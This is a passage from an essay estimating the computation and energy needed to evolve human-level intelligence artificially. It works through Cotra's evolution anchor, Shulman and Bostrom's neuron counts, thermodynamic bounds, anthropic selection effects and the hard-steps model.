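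Winfield's most serious reason is the need for co-evolution. He thought researchers would have to build "scaffolds", whole ecosystems of artificial creatures, and that keeping one going long enough to make progress would itself be a long-term challenge. He thought the energy needed would probably be many orders of magnitude more than his chart indicated.

Whether he is right about the orders of magnitude depends on the size of the other creatures' brains. Suppose the main species needs 100 other species, each with ten times its population and brains that take a hundredth as much computation to run. Each would add a tenth of the main species' computation, so together they would multiply the total by eleven. If they were instead rivals with equally large brains and equal numbers, they would multiply it by about a hundred. Insects and worms would add little computation unless there were vast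 numbers of them.

Simulating bodies and their surroundings also takes energy. Winfield cites work by Joshua Auerbach and Josh Bongard, who evolved the bodies of virtual machines along with their controllers. The machines only had to move across ridged, icy ground, yet the project took 100 CPU-years on a supercomputing cluster, nearly 90,000 times as long as the ten-hour workstation run. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the larger one covers a whole programme of experiments, but the gap suggests that simulating bodies and landscapes can take a great deal of computation without any increase in intelligence.

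*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects several estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment. One, by the forecaster Nuño Sempere, ranges from 5 × 10^27 to at least 4 × 10^29 FLOP. On current chips that would take between 0.005 and 0.4 EJ, less than the million lives would need. Another estimate, for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule, is 10^60 FLOP, which would take thousands of times more energy than the Sun will give off in its lifetime.

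The right figure depends on how much detail a world needs before intelligence can evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours trying to find the least detailed world that would suffice, then gave up. Nobody would simulate every molecule, since a single molecule rarely affects whether a hunted animal survives. But a world that is too simple has no problems that reward intelligence, and evolved creatures are known for exploiting flaws in a simulator instead of learning what their designers intended.

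Together, these allowances can easily add back the energy that the correction removed. The 400 million hominid lives require 190 EJ. Ten attempts would require 1,900 EJ, and an ecosystem that multiplies the energy by eleven would raise the total to about 21,000 EJ, or 35 years of the world's energy. Giving each candidate five upbringings instead of one would raise it to just over 100,000 EJ, which is about Winfield's original estimate.

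## Counting the computation done by evolving nervous systems

Winfield scaled up from a 100-neuron robot. Other researchers have instead estimated the computation needed to simulate the nervous systems of all the animals that were subject to natural selection. They take the number of candidates the search would need from natural history, so they don't have to guess it. Their totals are far higher than Winfield's. The best known, 10^41 FLOP, would take about a million times as much energy as his 100,000 EJ.

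### Insects, and how much detail a neuron needs

Shulman and Bostrom left most of life out of their count. The Earth has 4 to 6 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single cells, but engineers who can plug in a computer don't have to reinvent the chemistry that gives cells their energy. If the discoveries that matter for AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, only animals with neurons need counting. And because a fitness test for intelligence would probably have to run each candidate's brain, the two authors added up neurons rather than animals:

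1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time.
2. A fruit fly has about 100,000 neurons. If every insect had that many, there would be 10^24 insect neurons.
3. Birds, reptiles, mammals, tiny crustaceans and other animals might raise the total tenfold, to 10^25.

The second step is meant to err on the high side. A honeybee has nearly a million neurons and an ant 250,000, but most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Humans add very little to the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with less than a ten-millionth of the world's neurons.

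Shulman and Bostrom then imagined a computer replaying a billion years of this in a single year. The speed it would need depends on how closely it has to imitate each neuron, and they gave a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. Multiplying their inputs row by row gives a different lower end:

| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons simulated as one unit | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
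| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The upper end matches the published estimate, but the lower end should be 10^34 operations per second, a thousand times the published figure of 10^31. That figure would allow each neuron only a thousandth of an operation per second. The saving from using simpler models may have been subtracted twice.

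The correction helps their argument. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they estimated that ordinary computers became ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. They concluded that even a century of this growth would not close the gap, but it would multiply computing power by about 10^15, just enough to reach 10^31. Reaching 10^34 would take 120 years, and reaching 10^44 nearly 190.

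The speeds assume a one-year run, and a computer running for ten years could be ten times slower. The totals in the last column don't depend on the length of the run, so they are the figures to compare with later work. Shulman and Bostrom thought a well-designed search could avoid many orders of magnitude of this computation, but they couldn't say how many.

### Nematodes and the evolution anchor

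The best-known count is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts when someone will be able to afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. TAI isn't quite the same as human-equivalent AI, though Ahuja and Schmidt note that the evolution estimate treats the two as roughly equal.

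Cotra made several estimates of the computation needed, each starting from a biological quantity, which she called an anchor. For the evolution anchor she used all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons:

- **Time.** The ancestors of animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago. That is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.
- **Animals.** Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, mostly tiny worms, are alive at any moment. She took 10^21.
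- **Computation per animal.** The nematode *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses by the count she used, and she allowed it 10,000 FLOP/s.

The worms together do 10^25 FLOP every second, and over 10^16 seconds that makes 10^41 FLOP.

Large brains add little to the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes, but there have been billions of people for only about two centuries. Cotra calls her worm the "average ancestor", but her total covers all the animals alive at any given time, most of which left no human descendants. In this respect, her total is closer to Winfield's upper bound, which counts all life, than to his lower bound.

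Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, even though they counted mainly insects. She may have given insects too little weight. A fruit fly has roughly 50 million synapses. At about one FLOP per synapse per second, close to her rate for the worm, 10^19 insects with fruit-fly brains would do 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, fifty times as much as the nematodes. The total would then be 5 × 10^42 FLOP. Most insects probably have smaller brains, and the difference is small compared with the spread of several orders of magnitude that Cotra gave her estimate.

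At 10^24 FLOP for a thirty-year human life, the evolution anchor is enough computation for 10^17 lives, a hundred billion times as many as the million tests in Winfield's projection.

### Why Cotra thought 10^41 was probably too much

Cotra thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that the evolution anchor, or less computation, would be enough even with the algorithms of 2020. One reason was how much trained networks could already do with far less computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, which the nematodes in her estimate perform in a hundredth of a second.

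Natural selection also did not minimise computation. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals the habitat can feed, and Cotra thought that populations had probably been far larger than a search would need. Survival is a noisy test of intelligence, since a clever animal can drown in a flood. An artificial environment could test for the desired behaviour more directly.

Her remaining reason was the size of the number. The largest training run anyone could afford in 2020 was almost twenty orders of magnitude smaller than 10^41 FLOP. A run of that size could train a network far bigger than the brain on far more data than anyone had used, and she doubted that even experts could be confident it would fail.

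Despite these savings, she left the estimate centred on 10^41. She suspected that she had missed some things that would need simulating, such as the precursors of neurons, or the DNA of early animals, which might take more computation than their few nerve cells. She did not work these out but let them offset the savings, which she called "an easy fudge".

She gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10 per cent, and kept another 10 per cent for the possibility that training would take more computation than any anchor suggested. She gave the rest to anchors that require less computation. The last column below converts her medians into world energy use at 10^12 FLOP per joule.

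| Anchor | Starting point | Median (FLOP) | Weight | World energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to about 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 9 minutes |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, with trials of seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 6 days |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 5 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with trials of up to a week or two | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 50 years |
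| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with trials of up to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 170,000 years |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 170 million years |

The lifetime anchor started at 10^24 FLOP, or 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds. Cotra multiplied it by about a thousand, partly because networks learn from far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, for example, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. She then ruled out or discounted amounts of computation that companies could already have paid for, which raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

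For the neural-network anchors, she multiplied three quantities: the computation the network does per second of experience, the length of each trial, and the number of trials. The length of a trial, or its horizon, is how long the network has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. She set the computation at around 10^16 FLOP per second of experience and gave the network about 3 × 10^14 parameters (adjustable numbers). From experience with existing networks, she expected the number of trials to be about 1,700 times the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which is 6.5 × 10^14. With trials a year long, the sum is

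10^16 × (3 × 10^7) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^38 FLOP,

which is close to her median for the long horizon.

She considered long trials because some abilities may take months to show. Evolution seems to have selected animals for learning new skills efficiently, and telling a good learner from a slightly better one could take most of a generation. Winfield expected long fitness tests for the same reason.

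Only the evolution anchor estimates the computation needed to repeat natural selection from simple nerve nets. Of the anchors with lower estimates, the genome anchor is the closest to artificial evolution. Natural selection searched among genomes of about 750 megabytes, not among all possible ways of wiring a brain, and Cotra estimated the computation needed to train something equally compact. Her estimate is about 30 million times lower than the evolution anchor, but she assumed that training such a compact system would scale as well as training an ordinary network does, and she doubted that researchers could design one soon.

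### How much computation could sunlight have powered?

In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the forecaster Ege Erdil estimated how much computation the Earth's energy supply would have allowed, instead of counting animals. He used the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature.

Ahuja and Schmidt set out his steps. The Earth takes in about 4 × 10^24 joules from the Sun each year and radiates it back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so a year's energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures. Erdil then reduced this for four reasons:

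- A FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures (two to three orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit (four to five orders).
- Evolution didn't use most of the energy (two to three orders).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (two orders).

Together these lower the estimate by ten to thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years, which is 10,000 times Cotra's anchor.

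His figure is a weaker upper limit than it appears, because he guessed the reductions for inefficiency and unused energy. Without them, the limit for a billion years of sunlight is between 10^51 and 10^52 FLOP. The most detailed neuron model in Shulman and Bostrom's range gives 4 × 10^51 FLOP. Animals' brains can't have done as much computation as the whole planet could have with perfect efficiency, so the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range must mostly reflect how much computation it takes to simulate a neuron in fine detail.

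Ahuja and Schmidt looked for a tighter limit by assuming that the same sunlight powered only as much computation per joule as a person does. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, calculates this rate by dividing the brain's FLOP/s either by the power the brain uses or by the power the whole body gets from food. The upper bounds are 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the brain's power and 2 × 10^40 using the body's, both slightly below Cotra's anchor. Their best guesses are 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37, respectively.

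Ahuja and Schmidt's results look far too low. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in a billion years, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at the brain's 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. Their best guess for the brain implies only 1.7 × 10^24 joules, less than half of what the Earth receives in one year. Their upper bound for the Landauer method, at 3 kelvin, implies nearly the same amount. They apparently converted one year of sunlight and never multiplied by a billion. They posted the work as an unpolished draft. With the full billion years of sunlight, the limit is two million times Cotra's anchor, too high to tell us much about the anchor.

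A more useful check starts from food, because animals can't run their brains on sunlight that photosynthesis doesn't capture. At Winfield's rates, photosynthesis has captured about 1.6 × 10^30 joules since our multi-celled ancestors appeared. Suppose animals ate a tenth of this, and their nervous systems used 2 per cent of what they ate. This share is a tenth of the human one, because most animals have much smaller brains for their size. If these nervous systems computed as efficiently as the human brain, they would have performed a total of 1.6 × 10^41 FLOP.

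The close match with Cotra's estimate is partly luck, since any of these inputs could be several times too high or too low. Nobody knows whether a worm's neurons do as much computation per joule as a person's. Still, the check suggests that 10^41 is a reasonable estimate of the computation nervous systems did, and that animals could not have eaten enough to power 10^45.

### Simulating the world as well as the brains

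Nuño Sempere objected that Cotra had counted the computation done by brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment, and he gave estimates for the latter. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's work, added that the computer would also have to simulate bodies of some kind to connect the brains to that environment. Neither claimed to know how much computation all this would take.

Sempere's examples were the hardware for playing the video game *Minecraft*, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere that ran at about 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Running either for 10^16 seconds would increase the evolution anchor by less than one part in a hundred billion. But these figures are for a single machine, and the *Minecraft* computer draws the world for only one player, while the evolution anchor includes 10^21 worms.

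Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, replied that if simulating the brains takes 10^25 FLOP/s, simulating their environment could take another 4 × 10^24 without changing the total much. Spread over the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square metres, that is nearly 10^12 FLOP/s for every 10-metre by 10-metre square, about as much as a good graphics card provides. He thought this was probably enough for detailed physics, and the simulation could use less by neglecting places with no animals.

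The budget for simulating surroundings looks much tighter per worm, at about 4,000 FLOP/s each. Kokotajlo calculated that giving every worm the computing power of a modest graphics card would raise the total computation by seven orders of magnitude, to about 10^48 FLOP. He didn't think the worms mattered that much, and preferred to imagine ten billion human-sized creatures, each with 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s for its surroundings. Cotra likewise expected environments to take much less computation than the agents in them.

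Sempere wasn't fully convinced, because things would have to move between squares, the empty regions would have to stay consistent with the busy ones, and all of this would need memory. Kokotajlo answered that he used the evolution anchor only as a loose upper limit for forecasts, where a few more orders of magnitude hardly mattered. That is fair for forecasting, but seven orders of magnitude matter a great deal when estimating what a rerun would require. The argument also doesn't establish whether worms can evolve usefully in a world with 4,000 operations a second per worm.

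*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* goes further and questions whether neurons are the right thing to count. DNA is what evolves, and an animal's thinking affects evolution only by changing its chances of surviving and breeding. Hearts and guts also change those chances, so the post concludes that a true upper bound would have to include them. This argument is the basis for the figure of 10^60 FLOP for a molecule-by-molecule simulation, although the post itself gives 10^70, which its inputs don't support.

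The argument is right that neural computation isn't the computation of natural selection itself. But testing a candidate's fitness means observing how it behaves, which requires running its brain. The test can simplify the heart to a pump, or leave it out, and still measure what it is meant to. Counting neurons is therefore sensible if the goal is to evolve intelligence, though it would be a strange choice if the goal were to recreate life.

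### Yudkowsky's attack on biological anchors

The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he argued that AI advances through new methods, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On this view, estimating how much computation current methods would need is pointless, because the first transformative AI will use methods that nobody has thought of. No amount of computation would have turned ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, into GPT-3. He expected new methods to bring AI much sooner than the anchors suggested.

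The writer Scott Alexander illustrated the point with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict when spaceships will arrive by plotting the growth of ships and calculating when one will be as big as the Moon. The scientist can measure the size of ships, but spaceflight depends on the invention of the rocket.

Carl Shulman and others replied that new methods in AI have mostly depended on hardware. They argued that researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of computation fairly soon after it becomes available to them, so the amount of computation still predicts progress, even if the methods change. Cotra had claimed only that researchers could probably work out, within a few years, how to combine the methods of 2020 with an amount of computation somewhere between that of a human lifetime and that of evolution. Lin also expected TAI to need a better method than deep learning,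 but unlike Yudkowsky, she thought the breakthroughs might take much longer than thirty years.

Events since 2020 have made the evolution anchor look less relevant to forecasting. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The nematodes in Cotra's estimate perform that much computation in about two seconds, yet GPT-4 could do more than evolution achieved in any two seconds. A commenter replying to Erdil under *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* dismissed the anchor altogether, arguing that nobody relying on it would have expected deep learning to succeed. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn instead proposed cutting its weight from 10 per cent to 3, on the grounds that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient.

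Forecasts built on the anchors have changed too. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report gives her median date for transformative AI as 2050. In a 2022 update, she brought it forward to about 2040. By 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt thought the framework was less informative than it had been, because people could now extrapolate from the progress of real systems instead.

All these criticisms concern when AI will arrive, not how much computation it would take to rerun evolution. The count of nervous systems is still relevant to estimating that computation. The serious doubts about the count are over which animals to include and how much of their world to simulate.

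### Converting the counts into joules

At 10^12 FLOP per joule, the evolution anchor would take 10^29 joules, or 10^11 EJ. That is nearly 170 million years of the world's energy use, and nearly 2 per cent of Winfield's upper bound for all the sunlight that life has ever captured. The Sun gives off that much energy in under five minutes, but almost none of it reaches Earth.

Better hardware would reduce the energy needed, up to a point. The table shows how long the world's present energy supply would take to power the computation in the evolution anchor and in Shulman and Bostrom's count with very simple neurons. The last row assumes hardware at the room-temperature Landauer limit, which *Bits per Joule* gives as about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, and 100 bit erasures per FLOP, the lower of Erdil's two values.

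| Efficiency | FLOP per joule | 10^41 FLOP | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current AI chips | 10^12 | 170 million years | 500 billion years |
| Human brain (central estimate) | 5 × 10^13 | 3.3 million years | 10 billion years |
| Landauer limit at room temperature | 3 × 10^18 | 50 years | 150,000 years |

Even on a computer as efficient as the brain, a full replay of the evolution anchor would take more energy than the world uses in three million years. If chips kept improving by 40 per cent a year, they would reach the Landauer limit in about 45 years. At that limit, the replay would still take as much energy as the world uses in half a century. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less, but nobody has built one that could work on this scale.

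Simulating animals with tiny brains would use almost all of this energy. Simulating Winfield's 400 million hominid lives would take 190 EJ, roughly two billionths of the total, so the energy needed depends mostly on whether the search could start with something like an ape or must start with a nerve net.

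## Whether one success on Earth shows that intelligence is easy to evolve

The estimates so far, from Winfield's based on captured sunlight to Cotra's based on nematodes, all count what happened on one planet. They depend on the assumption that rerunning Earth's evolution would probably produce something as intelligent as a person again. But intelligence might be so unlikely to evolve that it never appears on almost any planet with life. We would still find ourselves on a planet where it did, because the others would have no intelligent observers.

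The failed planets would then add to the computation a rerun needs, just as failed runs do. The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP would grow to 10^44 if one planet in a thousand succeeded, and to 10^50 if one in a billion did.

Shulman and Bostrom describe two extremes. In Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve in small steps from the simplest nervous systems to ours, and most planets with life evolve human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one living planet in 10^1000 evolves it, while the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. Either way, every civilisation that studies its past will find that evolution produced it, a bias called an observation selection effect.

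In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. We could easily have lived on a planet without bats or dolphins, so finding sonar here is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve. If we thought it equally likely that 1 per cent or 100 per cent of planets with observers have sonar, finding it on ours would make the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. We can't reason about intelligence in the same way, because we could not have found it missing.

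### A coin toss and two rules for observers

Philosophers disagree about whether our existence is evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you discover that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

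One answer uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which has you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as part of. Before you see your number, heads and tails are equally likely. Everyone has a low number under heads, but only one person in a hundred does under tails. Seeing a low number therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101.

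The other answer adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers. Before you see the number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the low number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is one half.

The same reasoning applies if the rooms are planets. Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of its members come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare those planets are. Our existence is therefore no evidence for either hypothesis, and we keep the odds we started with. Under SIA, Non-hard Intelligence becomes 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because people like us would exist on 10^1000 times as many planets if it were true. Shulman and Bostrom say that even if all the other evidence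 made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, a believer in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

As that bet shows, almost no biological discovery could change SIA's answer, which is uncomfortable. SIA also requires anyone who gives even a tiny chance to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us to become certain that it does. It can also make people nearly certain that they live in a computer simulation, because simulations could contain far more people with our experiences than planets ever will.

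SIA doesn't show that simulating one Earth would be enough to evolve intelligence. If most observers like us are simulated, the number of such observers depends on how much of the universe's computing material civilisations claim. Even sparse civilisations could claim most of it, so more frequent ones would add few observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, the evolution anchor would rise to 10^45 FLOP.

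SSA has problems of its own. Its answer depends on the reference class, which the rule doesn't specify. If you count only people who have found a low number on their door, everyone in the class sees the same thing under heads and tails, and the probability of heads returns to one half. SSA also supports the Doomsday Argument, which applies the coin-toss reasoning to birth order instead of room numbers. By this argument, being among the first hundred billion or so humans is strong evidence that there will never be trillions. Several philosophers have proposed SIA to avoid that conclusion.

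Someone who rejects SIA needs evidence that could have turned out differently on a planet with observers. In the evolutionary record, this evidence comes from abilities that evolved outside our own lineage and from the dates of evolutionary events.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Moravec used octopuses and birds to argue that intelligence is easy to evolve. Much of his evidence remains valid despite the selection effect, because we would exist whether or not octopuses were clever.

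The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes, was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. It had a primitive nerve net, from which octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and may match the non-human great apes in several other abilities.

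Learning and tool use evolved separately in distantly related animals, which biologists call convergent evolution. This rules out some ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve. If these abilities had needed a one-in-a-billion accident after the first nervous systems appeared, we should expect to find them only among our own ancestors and close relatives.

This evidence doesn't rule out luck. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. That event could have required any amount of luck, and so could some inconspicuous feature of the early nervous system that later allowed brains to grow. They compare this with eyes, which evolved in many lineages but always with opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins that their common ancestor already had. Luck with the environment may also have played a part.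 Crows and elephants both descend from survivors of the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and may owe their opportunities to it.

No lineage other than ours has reached human-level intelligence. A crow's intelligence might depend on methods that can't be extended to language or science, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess but do little else. We can't infer from convergent evolution how hard it is to get from a crow or an ape to a human.

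The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence on Earth isn't strong evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve. Humans occupy the niche of dominant tool user and have driven many other species extinct. If the first such species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

### How separately did bird and mammal brains evolve?

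Crows would be weaker evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve if birds and mammals had inherited the important circuits from their common ancestor. Biologists argued about this for decades, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence evolved at least twice in vertebrate animals* (2025). Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Birds have clumps of neurons instead, and anatomists a century ago inferred from this that birds acted mostly by reflex. From the 1960s, Harvey Karten argued that the bird and mammal circuits share an origin. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the two structures must have evolved separately because they grow from different parts of the pallium, a brain region found in all vertebrates.

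Papers published in *Science* in 2025 mostly support Puelles. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña, Fernando García-Moreno and their colleagues studied how the pallium develops and found that the neurons for cognitive tasks form in different places and at different times in bird and mammal embryos, according to *Rethinking brain evolution*.

Bastienne Zaremba, Henrik Kaessmann and García-Moreno led a second study, which measured gene activity in individual bird brain cells and compared those cells with ones from mammals and reptiles. Birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons found in other vertebrates; these neurons damp down activity. But most of the birds' excitatory neurons, which pass signals on, evolved differently, according to the University of the Basque Country's *Birds have developed complex brains independently from mammals*.

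Some neurons in two distant regions of the bird brain are very similar, although they form in different places in the embryo. Kaessmann, in AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution*, says biologists should therefore rethink the idea that a neuron's birthplace fixes its final role. If so, a difference in birthplace is weaker evidence of separate evolution than Puelles assumed, and the case for separate evolution rests more on the genetic comparison.

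For an artificial search, the findings suggest that a simple vertebrate brain can evolve into an intelligent one by more than one route. They aren't evidence about a search that starts from scratch, because birds and mammals both began with a pallium and the same set of inhibitory neurons.

### Why hard steps all seem to take the same time

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth was within a factor of two of the Sun's whole stable lifetime. He saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the life of a star, so he thought it unlikely that the two would happen to match. He concluded that the average time needed to evolve intelligence was probably either much shorter or much longer than the Sun's lifetime (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025, *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*).

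If intelligence typically needed much less time to evolve than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to find ourselves on a young Earth. If it needed much more, most planets would run out of time, and the few successes would often come late. Carter preferred the second explanation and proposed that our evolution included one or two hard steps, each of which would on average take longer than a planet stays habitable.

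In *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson developed the idea by imagining people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes 0.01 hours on average, and each of the others takes ten times as long as the last, up to 100 hours. Almost everybody fails, and we hear only about the successes. In one successful run, the three longest times are 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. These times don't show which lock normally takes one hour and which takes a hundred, because anybody who spent much longer on a lock would have run out of time. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs.

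We therefore can't infer from the timing how hard the steps were, but we can use it to limit how many there were. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which will probably end in about a billion years. Among planets where intelligence eventually evolves, the share where it evolves as early as it did here is 0.8^n. The last column uses a formula from *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025) and a habitable period of 5.7 billion years.

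| Number of hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth | Average time of the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.9 billion years |
| 4 | 41% | 4.6 billion years |
| 7 | 21% | 5.0 billion years |
| 20 | 1% | 5.4 billion years |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion | 5.6 billion years |

Four steps best fit the appearance of humans after about 4.6 billion years, but anything from one to seven is plausible. Carter started with a smaller number because he expected the Earth to remain habitable as long as the Sun stayed stable. He raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007).

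Hundreds of lucky breakthroughs in brain design are very unlikely under this model. Several hard steps are also unlikely to have come close together. If there were four hard steps and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that any of the other three fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.4 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period contained at most one hard step.

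Carter's model leaves out some kinds of bad luck. Suppose most planets quickly evolve a type of nervous system that can never support human-level thought, and it fills every niche before a better type can appear. Intelligence would then be rare, but the dates of evolutionary steps would look ordinary on the planets where it did evolve. Catastrophes could also undo evolutionary steps. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, by Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, adds this possibility to the model. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring such setbacks leads to an underestimate of the number of hard steps, though only a slight one at plausible rates of catastrophe.

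### Were the steps improbable at all?

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are thought improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but the paper gives two other explanations for that.

One possible explanation for an event that seems unique is that similar events happened several times but the other lineages died out. The ancestors of plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and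 died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that they had existed.

The other possibility is that the first origin of life prevented later ones. Early life may have eaten or outcompeted any life that began later, and oxygen from photosynthesis eventually destroyed the chemical conditions in which life could start.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans evolved so late because the atmosphere previously had too little oxygen for them. Judging by the highest-altitude permanent settlements, people need 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9 per cent of the Earth's history. On this account, most of the delay was the time the planet took to become habitable for humans. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a disproof of it.

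Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any one of the steps might have been delayed until conditions were suitable. But he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if the gaps between the steps were roughly equal, and about as long as the time the Earth has left. He also asks why we see no sign of other civilisations if intelligence is common.

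The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. Watson, who defends the model, advises choosing candidates that are well spaced, so a list that follows his advice will be well spaced whether or not the model is right. The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is also hard to interpret, because the obstacle could be travelling between stars rather than evolving intelligence.

Watson accepts part of the criticism. He estimates that after photosynthesis and complex cells appeared, the planet needed a total of about 1.5 billion years to adjust before the next step could occur. Including this delay reduces the best fit from four hard steps to two or three, one of which is the origin of humans. He sees no fundamental reason why a species capable of technology could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years.

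Mills and colleagues' alternative faces a serious difficulty. On their own figures, animals had enough oxygen for a human way of life for about 400 million years before any of them built a civilisation. They suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our close relatives, and that our species then eliminated its rivals. That could explain why only one such species exists today, but not why none appeared 100 or 200 million years ago. Something else must have been missing, or the last step was improbable.

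Astronomers may be able to test whether some of the steps toward intelligence were hard. Oxygen-rich air should be extremely rare on other planets if photosynthesis was a hard step, but common on Earth-like planets that are old enough if there were no hard steps. Neither result would show whether the step from ape to human was hard.

### How much luck could add to the cost of a rerun

Forecasts based on evolution have mostly left out the selection effect. Together, the evidence from convergence and timing narrows down where the evolution anchor might need correcting, but it doesn't give a single number to multiply the anchor by.

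The anchor starts with the first neurons, so it doesn't depend on how much luck it took for life, photosynthesis and complex cells to evolve before then. On the current evidence, the main later developments that could still have required extreme luck are some feature of the early nervous system and the step from clever animals to people.

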